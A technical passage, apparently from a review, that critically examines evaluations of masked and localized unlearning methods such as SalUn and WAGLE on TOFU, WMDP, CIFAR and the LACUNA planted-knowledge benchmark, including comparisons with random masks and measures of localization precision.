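The other four trailed by 0.03 to 0.16. The new method was ahead in 19 of 20 comparisons, but random selection nearly matched it and beat seven of the other nine methods under both losses.

Even the small lead over random selection is uncertain. Qian and colleagues caution that the margins are not paired, because each one adds the fixed mask's lead over the other method to the average gain from revision, and these come from different sets of runs. The fixed mask led random selection by 0.003 with NPO and 0.002 with SimNPO, while the average gain from revision was 0.002 with NPO and 0.005 with SimNPO. With SimNPO, the fixed mask alone trailed both GRAIL and FILA's ratio.

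WAGLE's poor result is weak evidence about how well it works as Jia and colleagues use it. They let most of the individual weights in a model change, whereas Qian and colleagues used the score to select about 0.3% of the value vectors in one model and 1% in the other. Ranking mistakes matter far more when the selection is that small. If Qian and colleagues kept the tiny $\gamma$ that Jia and colleagues chose for TOFU, the score would also have favoured units important to both the forget and retain sets.

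### Results on LACUNA

LACUNA tests unlearning of personal details planted in known weights of a model. The choice of mask mattered more here. With NPO, average $J$ across the ten comparison methods ranged from 5.09 to 6.54, and random selection was second from last at 5.11. The ranking also depended on the loss. The Projected Causal method fell from first with NPO to eighth with SimNPO, while FILA's ratio rose from eighth to second.

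Qian and colleagues then compared their revised masks directly with three of these methods under each loss, using 12 matched runs per comparison. The revised masks had the higher average in all six comparisons, by 0.43 to 0.85 with NPO and by 0.50 to 0.57 with SimNPO. These comparisons are stronger evidence than the TOFU margins, but results vary a good deal between sets of runs. The other methods had scored 0.3 to 0.9 higher in the earlier ten-method test. Projected Causal, for example, had averaged 6.54 there with NPO, above the revised masks' 6.19 in the direct comparison.

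With gradient difference, five of the eight other methods did better than the revised masks. Projected Causal had an average $J$ of 109.7, compared with 102.6 for the revised masks. Values of $J$ are not comparable between losses. Most of the gap came from one type of personal detail, birth city, on which all eight methods beat the revised masks. After seeing this, Qian and colleagues repeated the analysis without birth city. The revised masks then led Projected Causal by 0.01 on average but lost five of nine runs. When the three remaining types were rerun with new random seeds, the revised masks trailed by 0.86.

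### What revision added

Gains from revising the mask were small everywhere. On LACUNA, average $J$ rose by 0.002 with NPO, 0.008 with SimNPO and 0.165 with gradient difference. The fixed mask already scored 102.5 with gradient difference. The 0.165 gain is an average over 12 runs, of which six improved and six tied, and the median gain was 0.0025. In the rerun with new seeds, the average gain was 0.01.

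The procedure keeps whichever of the five models has the highest $J$, and one of the five uses the original mask. The paper reports the same $J$ it used to choose the model, so the gain from revision can't be negative, and the absence of losses is not evidence for revising. Some of the gain may also be luck in the measurement. Choosing the model on one set of questions and reporting results on another would show how much of the gain is real.

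A better probe would not have changed much. With gradient difference, running all five masks every time and picking the best would have raised $J$ by 0.28 on average, or less than 0.3%. This is probably because the alternative masks shared at least 90% of their groups with the original and could affect only the last 40 steps.

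## Comparing masked updates with full updates and random masks

Unlike ordinary unlearning, masked unlearning freezes some weights and uses a score to choose which ones. Comparing a masked run with a full update measures the combined effect of freezing weights and choosing them by score. Comparing the masked run with one that uses a random mask of the same size isolates the effect of the score, because both runs freeze the same number of weights.

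### Making the runs comparable

All runs should use the same losses, data and number of steps. On TOFU, changing the forget loss alone would hide the effect of almost any mask.

The learning rate needs separate tuning for each kind of run, since a small mask makes the early steps shorter. Each kind of run should also get the same amount of tuning, which is easy to get wrong because masked runs have an extra setting, mask size. Suppose a researcher tries five learning rates for the full update and five at each of four mask sizes. If the results differed only by chance, the best of the 20 masked runs would still beat the best of the five full updates 80% of the time. Fan and colleagues tuned both learning rate and mask size for SalUn, but only learning rate for the same method without a mask.

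A random mask should ideally match the tested mask's size within each weight matrix, not just in total. On TOFU, WAGLE's mask froze a disproportionate share of the query and key matrices in attention, whereas a uniformly random mask freezes the same share of every matrix. If WAGLE outperforms the random mask, the reason could be that it freezes more of those matrices, which doesn't require scoring individual weights. Shuffling WAGLE's mask within each matrix would test this, because it changes which weights are frozen but not how many in each matrix.

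Several seeds are also necessary, and several random masks, because one draw may be lucky.

### The forgetting-retention curve

Any unlearning method can produce more forgetting with harder training, but this usually reduces utility. A single run therefore shows only one point on the trade-off curve between forgetting and utility. Lee and colleagues attribute the uncertainty about localized unlearning to a lack of thorough evaluation of this trade-off. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) warn that rankings based on one checkpoint per method are unreliable, because the rule for choosing the checkpoint affects which method looks best. They rank methods by the area under the whole curve.

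A simple version of the calculation starts with several runs of one method, where run $j$ reaches forgetting $f_j$ and utility $u_j$. Forgetting is 0 for the original model and 1 at the target, such as the behaviour of a model retrained without the forget set. For each level of forgetting, the curve gives the best utility among the runs that forget at least that much:

$$U(f) = \max\{u_j : f_j \ge f\}, \qquad A = \int_0^1 U(f)\,df$$

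If no run reaches $f$, then $U(f)$ is 0. Here are three invented runs of a full update and three of a masked one:

| Learning rate | Full update: forgetting / utility | Masked update: forgetting / utility |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 / 0.88 | 0.20 / 0.89 |
| Medium | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.50 / 0.85 |
| High | 0.95 / 0.45 | 0.80 / 0.75 |

The full update is better than the mask wherever the two forget equally. Its utility is higher by 0.03 at a forgetting level of 0.50 and by 0.05 at 0.80. Its area is $0.5\times0.88 + 0.3\times0.80 + 0.15\times0.45 = 0.75$, and the mask's is 0.66. The mask looks better at the high learning rate, where it gives up some forgetting but keeps far more utility, and its average of forgetting and utility is 0.78, compared with 0.70 for the full update. At the medium rate the ranking reverses, with 0.68 for the mask and 0.80 for the full update.

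The area also has weaknesses. Most of the full update's lead here comes from its run at 0.95, a level the mask never reached. Up to 0.80, the area is 0.68 for the full update and 0.66 for the mask. Adding a run can never reduce the area, so both methods need the same number of runs. Two curves can also cross, and then the better method depends on how much forgetting the user needs.

An alternative that takes less compute is to set a minimum utility and compare how much each method forgets while meeting it. With a minimum of 0.80, the full update reaches a forgetting score of 0.80 and the mask reaches 0.50. With a minimum of 0.75 they tie, which shows how coarse this comparison is with only three runs per method.

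Such comparisons are rare, probably because they take so much computing time. Testing a full update, a scored mask and a random mask at five settings with three seeds takes 45 runs. If each run takes 30 minutes, as in Jia and colleagues' TOFU experiments, testing one forget loss takes more than 22 hours.

### SalUn's gains

Fan and colleagues tested SalUn mainly with the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. They unlearned a random 10% of the training images and compared the result with a model retrained without them. The comparison used four measures, including the score of a membership-inference attack, which predicts whether an image was in the training data. Random labelling, which trains the model on wrong labels for the images to be forgotten, differed from the retrained model by an average of 7.15 points. Adding SalUn's mask reduced the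 gap to 1.15 points.

| Measure (%) | Retrained | Random labelling | Random labelling with SalUn's mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on forget images | 5.2 | 7.6 | 2.9 |
| Accuracy on remaining training images | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Accuracy on test images | 94.3 | 92.8 | 93.9 |
| Membership-inference score | 12.9 | 37.4 | 14.4 |

About 96% of the improvement comes from the membership-inference score. Random labelling without the mask scored 24 points higher than the retrained model on this measure, and adding the mask removed nearly all of that gap. Both methods' error on the forget images differed from the retrained model's by the same amount, in opposite directions.

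The mask helped less with other unlearning methods. It reduced the average gap for gradient ascent only from 4.12 to 4.06. For fine-tuning only on the remaining images, the gap fell from 3.78 to 2.37, but test accuracy also fell, from 94.1% to 89.9%. Freezing half the weights is supposed to protect accuracy, so the masked run was probably more aggressive. Fan and colleagues tuned the learning rate within a range, and a setting that causes more forgetting can bring the model closer to the retrained one on average even if test accuracy falls.

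Results for removing half the training images are harder to interpret. The main table gives an average gap of 6.65 for random labelling and 2.65 for SalUn, but an appendix table gives 4.95 for random labelling, apparently because it repeats the measurements from the 10% experiment. SalUn has the smaller gap either way, but its accuracy on the remaining images was 94.3%, compared with 99.6% without the mask.

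None of these classification results includes a random mask. Fan and colleagues used one only with an image generator that they trained to forget airplanes. With the random mask, the generator sometimes produced noise when prompted for an airplane, and its other images got worse. The images looked better with SalUn. Fan and colleagues show this through sample pictures, without measurements.

### WAGLE on TOFU

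Jia and colleagues included a random mask in their TOFU experiments. Their efficacy score averages four measures, one of which they call forget quality. The table also gives the average of the other three.

| Forget loss | Weights updated | Efficacy | Efficacy without forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | All | 0.516 | 0.546 | 0.812 |
| | Random mask | 0.495 | 0.553 | 0.809 |
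| | WAGLE mask | 0.535 | 0.537 | 0.813 |
| NPO | All | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.562 |
| | Random mask | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.423 |
| | WAGLE mask | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.619 |
| Refusal-based | All | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.889 |
| | Random mask | 0.719 | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| | WAGLE mask | 0.742 | 0.732 | 0.894 |

Compared with full updates and random masks, WAGLE has the best efficacy and utility under every loss. With NPO, it forgets about as much as a full update and raises utility from 0.562 to 0.619, whereas a random mask lowers utility to 0.423.

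The efficacy gains depend heavily on forget quality, which Jia and colleagues measure differently from TOFU. TOFU's measure increases with similarity to the reference model, and *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the benchmark's criterion for forgetting as a p-value above 0.1. Jia and colleagues' measure gives a high score for any difference between the forget and retain sets. A model that never learned the forget set should therefore score close to 1, but so should one that answers every forget question with nonsense.

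If forget quality is excluded from the efficacy score, WAGLE has no advantage with gradient difference. It forgets slightly less than the full update, while the random mask forgets slightly more. With the refusal-based loss, about three quarters of WAGLE's efficacy gain over the full update comes from forget quality.

The NPO result is the most striking, but all three runs are close to the top of the efficacy scale. Their answers to forget questions shared almost no wording with the correct ones, with Rouge scores of 0.03 or less, far below the 0.35 that Wuerkaixi and colleagues treated as sufficient. In one of the paper's examples, both the full update and the WAGLE run answered a forget question with unreadable characters. At this stage, further training barely changes efficacy but can keep lowering utility, so the differences in utility could partly reflect how far each run continued past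 sufficient forgetting.

The random mask's low utility is also puzzling. If it froze 5% to 20% of the weights, as WAGLE's masks generally did, its first steps would be only 3% to 11% shorter than a full update's, so it should behave much like a full update, perhaps a little more gently. Instead, it lost another 0.14 of utility. Jia and colleagues searched over learning rates for each task and method, so the runs may have used different rates, and the table has no error bars for variation between seeds.

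With NPO, LoRA had slightly lower efficacy than WAGLE (0.940) but higher utility (0.680). LoRA did better on questions about real authors and world facts, while WAGLE did better on the retained fictitious authors. Without a curve of efficacy against utility for each method, it is unclear which is better.

### WAGLE on other tasks

WAGLE's advantage over a full update is larger on WMDP, where guessing gives 25% accuracy.

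| Method | Biology accuracy | Cybersecurity accuracy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.9% | 44.0% | 58.2% |
| Gradient difference, full update | 33.9% | 34.8% | 44.6% |
| Gradient difference, LoRA | 30.7% | 33.7% | 43.5% |
| Gradient difference, WAGLE | 32.2% | 30.4% | 55.3% |
| NPO, full update | 33.2% | 29.4% | 37.5% |
| NPO, WAGLE | 30.2% | 29.2% | 50.3% |

With gradient difference, WAGLE forgot more than the full update and avoided nearly 80% of its drop in MMLU score. Overshooting is a less plausible explanation here than on TOFU, because accuracy was still above chance and WAGLE was better on all three measures.

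However, Jia and colleagues did not report results for a random mask on WMDP, so the gain could come from freezing any modest share of the weights, or from having mask size as an extra setting to tune. Anjarlekar and Pombra found that masks from three different scores gave nearly the same cybersecurity and MMLU results with NPO, which suggests that the exact choice of weights matters little on this task. The full updates may also be weak baselines, because Li and colleagues' three-layer method made the model forget more biology with far less damage to MMLU. That method uses a different loss and does not score weights.

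The two NPO runs also have different objectives. Jia and colleagues weighted the retain loss at 4 for the full update and at 1 for WAGLE. A heavier weight should help the full update keep its general knowledge, so the difference probably didn't create WAGLE's lead in MMLU, but it makes the size of that lead hard to interpret.

The gains were smaller on two further tasks, which both used the refusal-based loss. When the model had to continue passages from the Harry Potter books, the overlap with the original text was 0.043 with WAGLE and 0.074 with a full update, down from 0.165 before unlearning. On a set of prompts that tend to elicit toxic replies, the average toxicity score was 0.054 with WAGLE and 0.066 with a full update, down from 0.071. Accuracy on general tasks was lower with WAGLE on both tasks, by 0.4 and 1.0 percentage points. These tests also did not include a random mask.

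*CLUE* (2025) introduces a method that selects neurons important for forgetting and separately identifies those that conflict with retention. The method outperformed other localization methods across a range of mask sizes on WMDP and on a toxicity task. Forgetting improved as the masks grew, while utility rose and fell irregularly. Testing several sizes makes the ranking less dependent on one favorable size, but outperforming other localization methods does not show that a method is better than a random mask.

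### A matched test on an image classifier

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, made the comparison missing from SalUn's classification results. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, then used random labelling to remove one class at a time. They tested ten classes from each dataset with three seeds. For each class, they compared SalUn's mask, which selected half the weights, with a random mask of the same size and a full update. All three used the same loss, data, number of steps and learning rate. The learning rate came from SalUn's published settings, so it should not have disadvantaged SalUn.

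In every case the model stopped predicting the forgotten class. Habbati and colleagues then checked whether its internal features still represented the class. They took five images of the class, averaged the features that the network computes just before its final layer, and classified new images by finding the nearest class average. The table shows how often this recovered the forgotten class:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
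|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 67.9% |
| SalUn's mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| Full update | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

An ordinary significance test can't establish that two masks work equally well, because it may fail to find a difference simply for lack of data. Habbati and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test. They decided in advance that differences of less than 5 percentage points would not matter, roughly the amount by which results varied between seeds. If $d$ is the average difference between two methods and $s$ is its standard error, the test computes

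$$t_1 = \frac{d+5}{s}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{5-d}{s}$$

A large $t_1$ rules out a true difference of −5 or lower, and a large $t_2$ rules out one of +5 or higher. The methods count as equivalent only if both are large enough. At the usual 5% level, this happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5.

On CIFAR-10, SalUn's mask differed from the random mask by −0.6 points and from the full update by −0.4. Both pairs passed the test, with p-values below 0.001. But none of the three methods reduced recovery by much more than a point from the original 94.3%. The choice of mask can make little difference when the underlying method leaves the features almost intact, so this result is stronger evidence against random labelling than against choosing weights carefully.

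The masks' results could differ more on CIFAR-100, because recovery fell from 68% to about the level of the retrained model. However, the results varied too much between classes for the test to be conclusive. Habbati and colleagues estimate that a conclusive test would need about 40 classes, four times as many as they tested.

They also trained a linear classifier on the features, using labelled examples from every class, to see whether it could identify the forgotten one. The masks differed by at most 0.6 points on this measure, and all comparisons passed the equivalence test. These small differences are more convincing than the test result, because the test's 5-point margin was almost as large as the whole gap between unlearning and retraining. SalUn's model scored 98.0% on CIFAR-10 and the retrained model 91.8%, while on CIFAR-100 the scores were 92.5% and 87.4%.

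The retrained models had 40 passes through the data, compared with 182 for the originals, so shorter training may explain some of their lower recovery. This doesn't affect the comparisons between masks.

### Why the masks gave similar results

Habbati and colleagues attribute the similarity to where the forget gradient is largest. They summed the squared gradients of the weights in each part of the network. The last two of the network's four main blocks and the final classification layer together accounted for about 92% of the total on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100. They argue that most of the update therefore stays in these late layers, whichever weights a mask selects.

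But those parts of a standard ResNet-18 also contain about 94% of its weights, so a random mask would place a similar share of its selected weights there. The forget gradient is no more concentrated there than the weights are, and on CIFAR-100 it is less concentrated. Only the random-label gradient on CIFAR-10, with about 99% there, is more concentrated than the weights. The masks do act on the same layers, but mainly because most of the network's weights are there.

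The choice of layers can also matter. In another experiment, Habbati and colleagues froze the last block and the final layer, so only the earlier 25% of the weights could change. The model's accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%. On CIFAR-100, however, the nearest-average method recovered the class 59.0% of the time, compared with 25.5% after SalUn. The linear classifier found it about equally often in both models. The early mask covered half as many weights as the others, so its location may not explain the whole difference, although tripling the learning rate left recovery almost unchanged at 59.4%.

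The paper's other explanation is that SalUn's masks are not specific to the class being forgotten. The mask for one class had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.397 with masks for other CIFAR-10 classes, about the same as its overlap of 0.395 with a mask computed from the retain set. Habbati and colleagues conclude that SalUn selects largely the same weights whatever it is meant to forget.

The numbers don't support that conclusion well. Two random masks that each cover half the weights have an expected overlap of 0.333. An overlap of 0.397 means that the masks share about 57% of their weights, compared with 50% by chance, so the masks for different classes are quite different. We don't know whether they differ because the classes do or because the scores are noisy. Computing two masks from separate images of the same class would help to answer this. An overlap of about 0.4 would mean that the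 selection is mostly noise, while a much higher overlap would show that it depends on the class.

Habbati and colleagues also report that SalUn's masks overlap with random masks exactly as much as chance predicts. Any mask would, however well chosen, because the random mask is drawn independently. The best evidence that the choice of weights made little difference is that different masks produced such similar models.

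### Selectivity in language models

The image results do not carry over directly to language models. Habbati and colleagues did not test transformers, and their main explanation depends on ResNet-18 having three quarters of its weights in the last block. The layers of a model such as LLaMA-2-7B are all the same size, so a scored mask and a random mask could differ much more in which layers they update. The experiment also focuses on what information remains in the features, while the evidence for SalUn and WAGLE is mostly about outputs and utility, so a mask could preserve more utility without removing any more information.

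SalUn came much closer to retraining than unmasked random labelling did, but given the matched experiment, this does not show that it found the weights responsible for the forget set. WAGLE's WMDP results for language models have the same limitation. They are good evidence that a tuned mask can beat a particular full update, but they don't show how much the score contributed.

On TOFU, the more direct test, WAGLE has a large advantage over a random mask only in utility with NPO, and those runs had forgotten far more than necessary. Scoring did less well in tests on MLP neurons. In Qian and colleagues' TOFU experiments, random selection nearly matched the best of ten methods, and Lee and colleagues found that random neurons beat those chosen by three localization methods.

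Mask size may explain some of the disagreement. Masks as large as WAGLE's overlap so much that even a very good score has little room to help. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) shows how strongly size can matter when a language model is learning instead of forgetting. It reports experiments in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, with updates limited to a small share of its weights. The table gives accuracy averaged over four training seeds, with two random masks at each size:

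| Update share | Mask based on Fisher information | Random masks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49.7% | 23.2% |
| 0.5% | 54.0% | 26.4% |
| 1% | 55.0% | 31.1% |
| 5% | 56.0% | 47.6% |

A full update took the model from 22.7% to 56.4%. At the smallest mask size, the scored mask achieved 80% of that gain, while random masks achieved almost none. The scored mask's lead shrank from 26 points at that size to 8 points when the masks covered 5% of the weights. If unlearning followed the same pattern, scores would matter most for masks covering less than a few percent of the weights and hardly at all at the sizes WAGLE uses.

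But the neuron experiments on TOFU used masks that small, and random selection still did well. Forgetting may be easier to achieve from many different places in the model. Learning to solve problems requires building a working procedure, but a disruption almost anywhere along the path that produces an answer can stop the model from giving it. If so, a random mask can also score well on tests of whether the model still gives the answer, even if the weights that store the fact have barely changed.

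## Checking whether the selected weights store the knowledge

Unlearning with a random mask can also stop a model from giving an answer, so successful forgetting is poor evidence that a mask contains the weights that store the fact. Checking this directly requires knowing where the model stores the fact, which nobody knows for facts learned in ordinary training.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that it is circular to run an attribution method and treat the weights it selects as the true location of the knowledge. Suppose integrated gradients selects 100 neurons for a fact, and a new score selects 80 of the same ones. Both methods could still be wrong, and if both rely on gradients, they could be wrong for the same reason.

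To control where a model stores new information, researchers choose some weights, train only those weights on it, and then test whether a method can find them.

### Planting a sentence in chosen neurons

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested whether localization methods can find neurons that were trained to store a particular sentence. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and GPT-2 and Pythia models, whose training data was older. For each sentence, they randomly picked 0.1% or 1% of the MLP neurons in a fresh copy of the model and trained only those neurons' value vectors until the model had memorized the sentence. Each localization method then selected a fixed share of the neurons in every layer. Recall is the share of the trained neurons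 that the method selected, so selecting 0.5% of the neurons at random gives a recall of about 0.5%.

They compared five methods:

- Zero-out switches off one neuron at a time and measures how much the loss on the sentence rises.
- Integrated gradients is the technique that Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons.
- Activations multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its value vector.
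- Slimming trains a multiplier between 0 and 1 for every neuron, keeping the loss on the sentence low while pushing the multipliers towards zero.
- Hard Concrete does the same but also pushes each multiplier to be close to either 0 or 1.

Slimming and Hard Concrete come from pruning, and both solve a problem of the form

$$\min_m\; \ell(x; m) + \lambda R(m)$$

where $\ell(x;m)$ is the loss on sentence $x$ with multipliers $m$, and $R$ is a penalty that grows with the number or size of the multipliers left on. They look for a small set of neurons that is enough to recite the sentence.

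A second test used text that the models had memorized in pretraining, whose true location in the model is unknown. Chang and colleagues collected 505 memorized passages for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT2-XL. They switched off the neurons that a method had selected for one passage, then measured how accurately the model still predicted that passage and the other memorized ones. This table gives the results for Pythia-6.9B, with the planted sentences stored in 0.1% of the neurons. Zero-out is missing because it took 8.5 hours per passage on this model.

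| Method | Recall, selecting 0.1% | Recall, selecting 0.5% | Accuracy lost on target passage, 0.5% off | Accuracy lost on other passages, 0.5% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 46.4% | 82.3% | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Slimming | 48.5% | 71.0% | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Activations | 34.0% | 59.5% | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 29.3% | 39.6% | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

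All the methods did far better than chance, so they carry information about where the planted sentence is stored. Hard Concrete reached a recall of 82% when it selected 0.5% of neurons, but that selection is five times as large as the planted set, so about five in six of the selected neurons held none of the sentence. Integrated gradients, which DEPN and SIMU use to choose neurons, was less reliable. When it selected as many neurons as the planted set contained, its recall ranged from 4% to 54% across the models and planting sizes.

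Planted sentences may also be easier to find than naturally learned ones. Planting changes only the value vectors, so it affects the Activations score mainly through their length. Packing a sentence into very few neurons probably makes their value vectors unusually long, which ordinary learning doesn't necessarily do. This could explain why Activations found more planted neurons than integrated gradients in Pythia-6.9B but removed less of the naturally memorized passages. It would also fit the finding that every method had higher recall when the sentence occupied 0.1% of the neurons instead of 1%. Chang and colleagues suggest that the information is more concentrated in that case. Ranking neurons only by the length of their value vectors would show how much of the recall comes from length.

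They also acknowledge that some of the trained neurons may not contribute to memorizing the sentence. Leaving out such neurons lowers a method's recall even though it isn't an error.

### Neurons that serve several passages

Switching off the neurons that Hard Concrete selected for one passage lowered accuracy on the other memorized passages by about a quarter as much as on the target. Integrated gradients did less damage to the other passages, but it also removed less of the target. When Hard Concrete switched off only 0.1% of the neurons, accuracy fell by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on the other passages, similar to integrated gradients at 0.5%. Integrated gradients did better in the same comparison on the smaller Pythia-2.8B.

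The unintended damage was mostly to passages on related subjects. In GPT2-XL, switching off the neurons for one postal address also harmed the model's memory of other addresses. The same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible, and between the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the methods fail to isolate the right neurons or the model uses the same neurons for related passages. If the model does share neurons this way, no mask of whole neurons can remove one address without affecting others, however good the score used to select them.

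Memorized text is also spread over many layers. In GPT2-XL, switching off about 300 neurons across 47 layers removed more of a passage than switching off 300 in any single layer, except near the bottom of the model, where doing so damaged every passage. Selecting a fixed share of neurons in each layer gave better recall than ranking all neurons together, because scores were larger in the lower layers and a single ranking selected few neurons higher up. For integrated gradients on GPT2-XL, a single ranking lowered recall at the 0.1% size from 13.8% to 2.5%. Masks that use one threshold for the whole model could have the same problem.

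### How LACUNA plants personal details

Chang and colleagues planted knowledge to test localization methods but did not unlearn it. LACUNA, a benchmark used in some of Qian and colleagues' experiments, extends this approach to unlearning. To build it, Boglioni and colleagues planted the details of 1,200 invented people in two OLMo models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They chose OLMo because its pretraining data and intermediate versions are public.

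They divided the invented people into six groups and gave each group its own mask, a random 5% of the individual weights in the attention and MLP matrices. The masks leave out the last two layers and do not overlap. They then continued pretraining the models on a mixture of ordinary text, documents about the people, and questions and answers about them. Text about a person could update only the weights in that person's group mask, while ordinary text could update every weight. This kept the models' general abilities close to their original level.

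Masks of 1% and 2% were too small for either model to memorize the details reliably. Masks made of whole neurons and attention heads worked about as well as scattered weights, but Boglioni and colleagues chose scattered weights because this required no assumptions about the architecture. Finally, they trained the last two layers on questions about 150 other people, so that the models would answer questions about personal details.

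The benchmark covers email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers. For each type, it has 100 people to forget and 100 to retain. The model could reproduce all of their details before unlearning. Three of the six groups supply the forget set and the other three the retain set. The details to forget are therefore stored in about 15% of the eligible weights, and the details to retain in a different 15%.

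The forget and retain sets always concern different types of detail because some methods performed poorly when both concerned the same type. This makes the task easier, since a model could pass the email test by losing the ability to answer any question about email addresses, without changing the weights that store the addresses. The retain set contains no email questions, so it would not reveal this loss.

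### Measuring localization precision

Localization precision measures how well the weights changed by unlearning match those that store the knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues calculate it as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). They give each weight a score, such as the size of its change during unlearning. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget mask has a higher score than a randomly chosen weight from outside it, with ties counting as half.

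Suppose a model has two weights in the forget mask, which change by 0.9 and 0.4, and three outside it, which change by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each forget weight with each outside weight gives six pairs. The first forget weight changes more than all three outside weights, and the second changes more than two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A method that changed every weight equally would score 0.5, and one that changed both forget weights more than any outside weight would score 1.

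The paper also tests several scores besides the size of the change. Some measure whether unlearning reversed the change made during planting, others compare the change with what the same method does to a model without planted details, and another combines all of these. The paper reports the highest AUC for each method, so each is judged by its most favorable result.

AUC also depends on how much of the forget mask a method changes. If a method changes a fraction $p$ of the weights in the forget mask and a fraction $q$ of those outside it, all by the same amount, then

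$$\text{AUC} = \frac12 + \frac{p-q}{2}$$

A mask can have a low AUC because it is small, even if it is perfectly placed. Suppose a method updates only 0.3% of the eligible weights, all of them in the forget mask. This changes 2% of the forget weights and no others, so the AUC is 0.51. Very large masks also have limited scores. A mask that covers 80% of the weights, including every forget weight, would score only about 0.62 if all its weights changed equally.

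### Current methods score near chance

Boglioni and colleagues tested three existing methods. SimNPO updates all the weights, while MemFlex trains only the modules it selects. AlphaEdit, a method from fact-editing research, calculates changes to the MLP output matrices that should leave other knowledge intact. The researchers applied AlphaEdit to layers 4 to 8 based on earlier findings about where models store facts, without locating the planted details.

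They also built an oracle, which runs gradient difference through the true forget mask. The table gives results for email addresses on the 1-billion-weight model. The forget and retain columns show the percentage of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the correct tokens before them. The last column gives the average change across four tests of general ability.

| Method | Localization precision (AUC) | Forget set (lower is better) | Retain set (higher is better) | Change in general ability |
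|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +1.0 points |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −2.9 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100.0% | −9.0 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.3 |

The precision scores hardly varied with the type of detail or model size. SimNPO scored between 0.512 and 0.516 throughout, and the other two methods never exceeded 0.501. The oracle scored high by design, because it cannot change any weight outside the forget mask.

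Even SimNPO's small lead over chance probably doesn't reflect a preference for the forget weights. Its AUC rose to 0.519 when Boglioni and colleagues also counted the retained people's weights as correct. If SimNPO changed forget and retain weights equally, its AUC for the forget weights alone would then be about 0.516, because 15 of every 85 weights outside the forget mask store retained details and comparisons with those weights would be at chance. The reported score is almost exactly the same, which tentatively suggests that SimNPO slightly favours weights that store any planted details, although the two figures may rest on different ways of scoring the changes.

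### Why gradients miss scattered weights

There is a simple reason to expect scores near 0.5. Suppose a weight matrix $W$ turns an input $x$ into an output $y = Wx$. For one token, the gradient of the loss at the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\, x_j$$

where $\delta_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to output $i$. The weight's own value does not appear. It affects the gradient only indirectly, as one of a great many weights that shape the model's output. If planting changed one weight in a matrix and left its neighbour alone, nothing in this formula would make the first weight's gradient larger. Gradient training therefore has little reason to concentrate on a random scatter of planted weights.

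Choosing which modules to update cannot raise the AUC much, because every sizeable module contains about 15% forget weights. MemFlex could do better only by changing the forget weights more than the other weights within its chosen modules. Boglioni and colleagues measured precision within the parts of the model that MemFlex and AlphaEdit each edit, and found it was no higher.

They did not test masks like SalUn's or WAGLE's. SalUn ranks weights by gradient size, so its masks would probably also be near chance. The same applies to WAGLE with the tiny $\gamma$ that Jia and colleagues used on TOFU, where the product of the forget and retain gradients probably dominates the score. With a large $\gamma$, WAGLE also uses the weight's value, but this may not help much because planting left few traces in the values. A classifier that Boglioni and colleagues trained to detect shifts in the weights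 had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.485, compared with 0.438 for random guessing.

Methods did better in Chang and colleagues' test partly because the planted units were whole value vectors. Switching off a neuron has an effect that depends on what its value vector contains, but the gradient used to train that vector doesn't depend on its contents. A gradient-based saliency score measures where a small change would affect the loss, so it can rank a weight highly even if the weight doesn't store the fact.

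Still, LACUNA may understate how often, in practice, masks select the weights that store the knowledge. In ordinary training, weights with large gradients tend to change most, and the same text may later produce large gradients there again. LACUNA breaks this link by choosing the storing weights at random. TOFU allows a partial check without planting knowledge in chosen weights. Researchers can subtract the model's weights before fine-tuning from those after it and see whether a mask favours the weights that changed most. Some of those changes would reflect the question-and-answer format, not the facts about the authors.

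### What the oracle gained

On the 1-billion-weight model, the oracle made the model forget email addresses more fully than the other methods, but MemFlex and SimNPO did better on phone numbers. The oracle preserved all the retained answers for every type of detail. Its advantage in general ability was clearest on the larger model, where SimNPO lost 25 to 31 points on MMLU, depending on the type of detail, while the oracle lost at most 1.5. Small differences on the other three ability tests mean little because their scores changed only in steps of 2 points, which suggests about 50 questions per test.

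Besides being more precise, the oracle uses a different loss from SimNPO and updates far fewer weights. On the larger model, its learning rate was also half of SimNPO's. If both used an Adam-family optimizer, SimNPO's first steps were about five times as long as the oracle's, which could explain some of the damage SimNPO did. Boglioni and colleagues did not run gradient difference with a full update or with a random mask of the oracle's size, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right weights.

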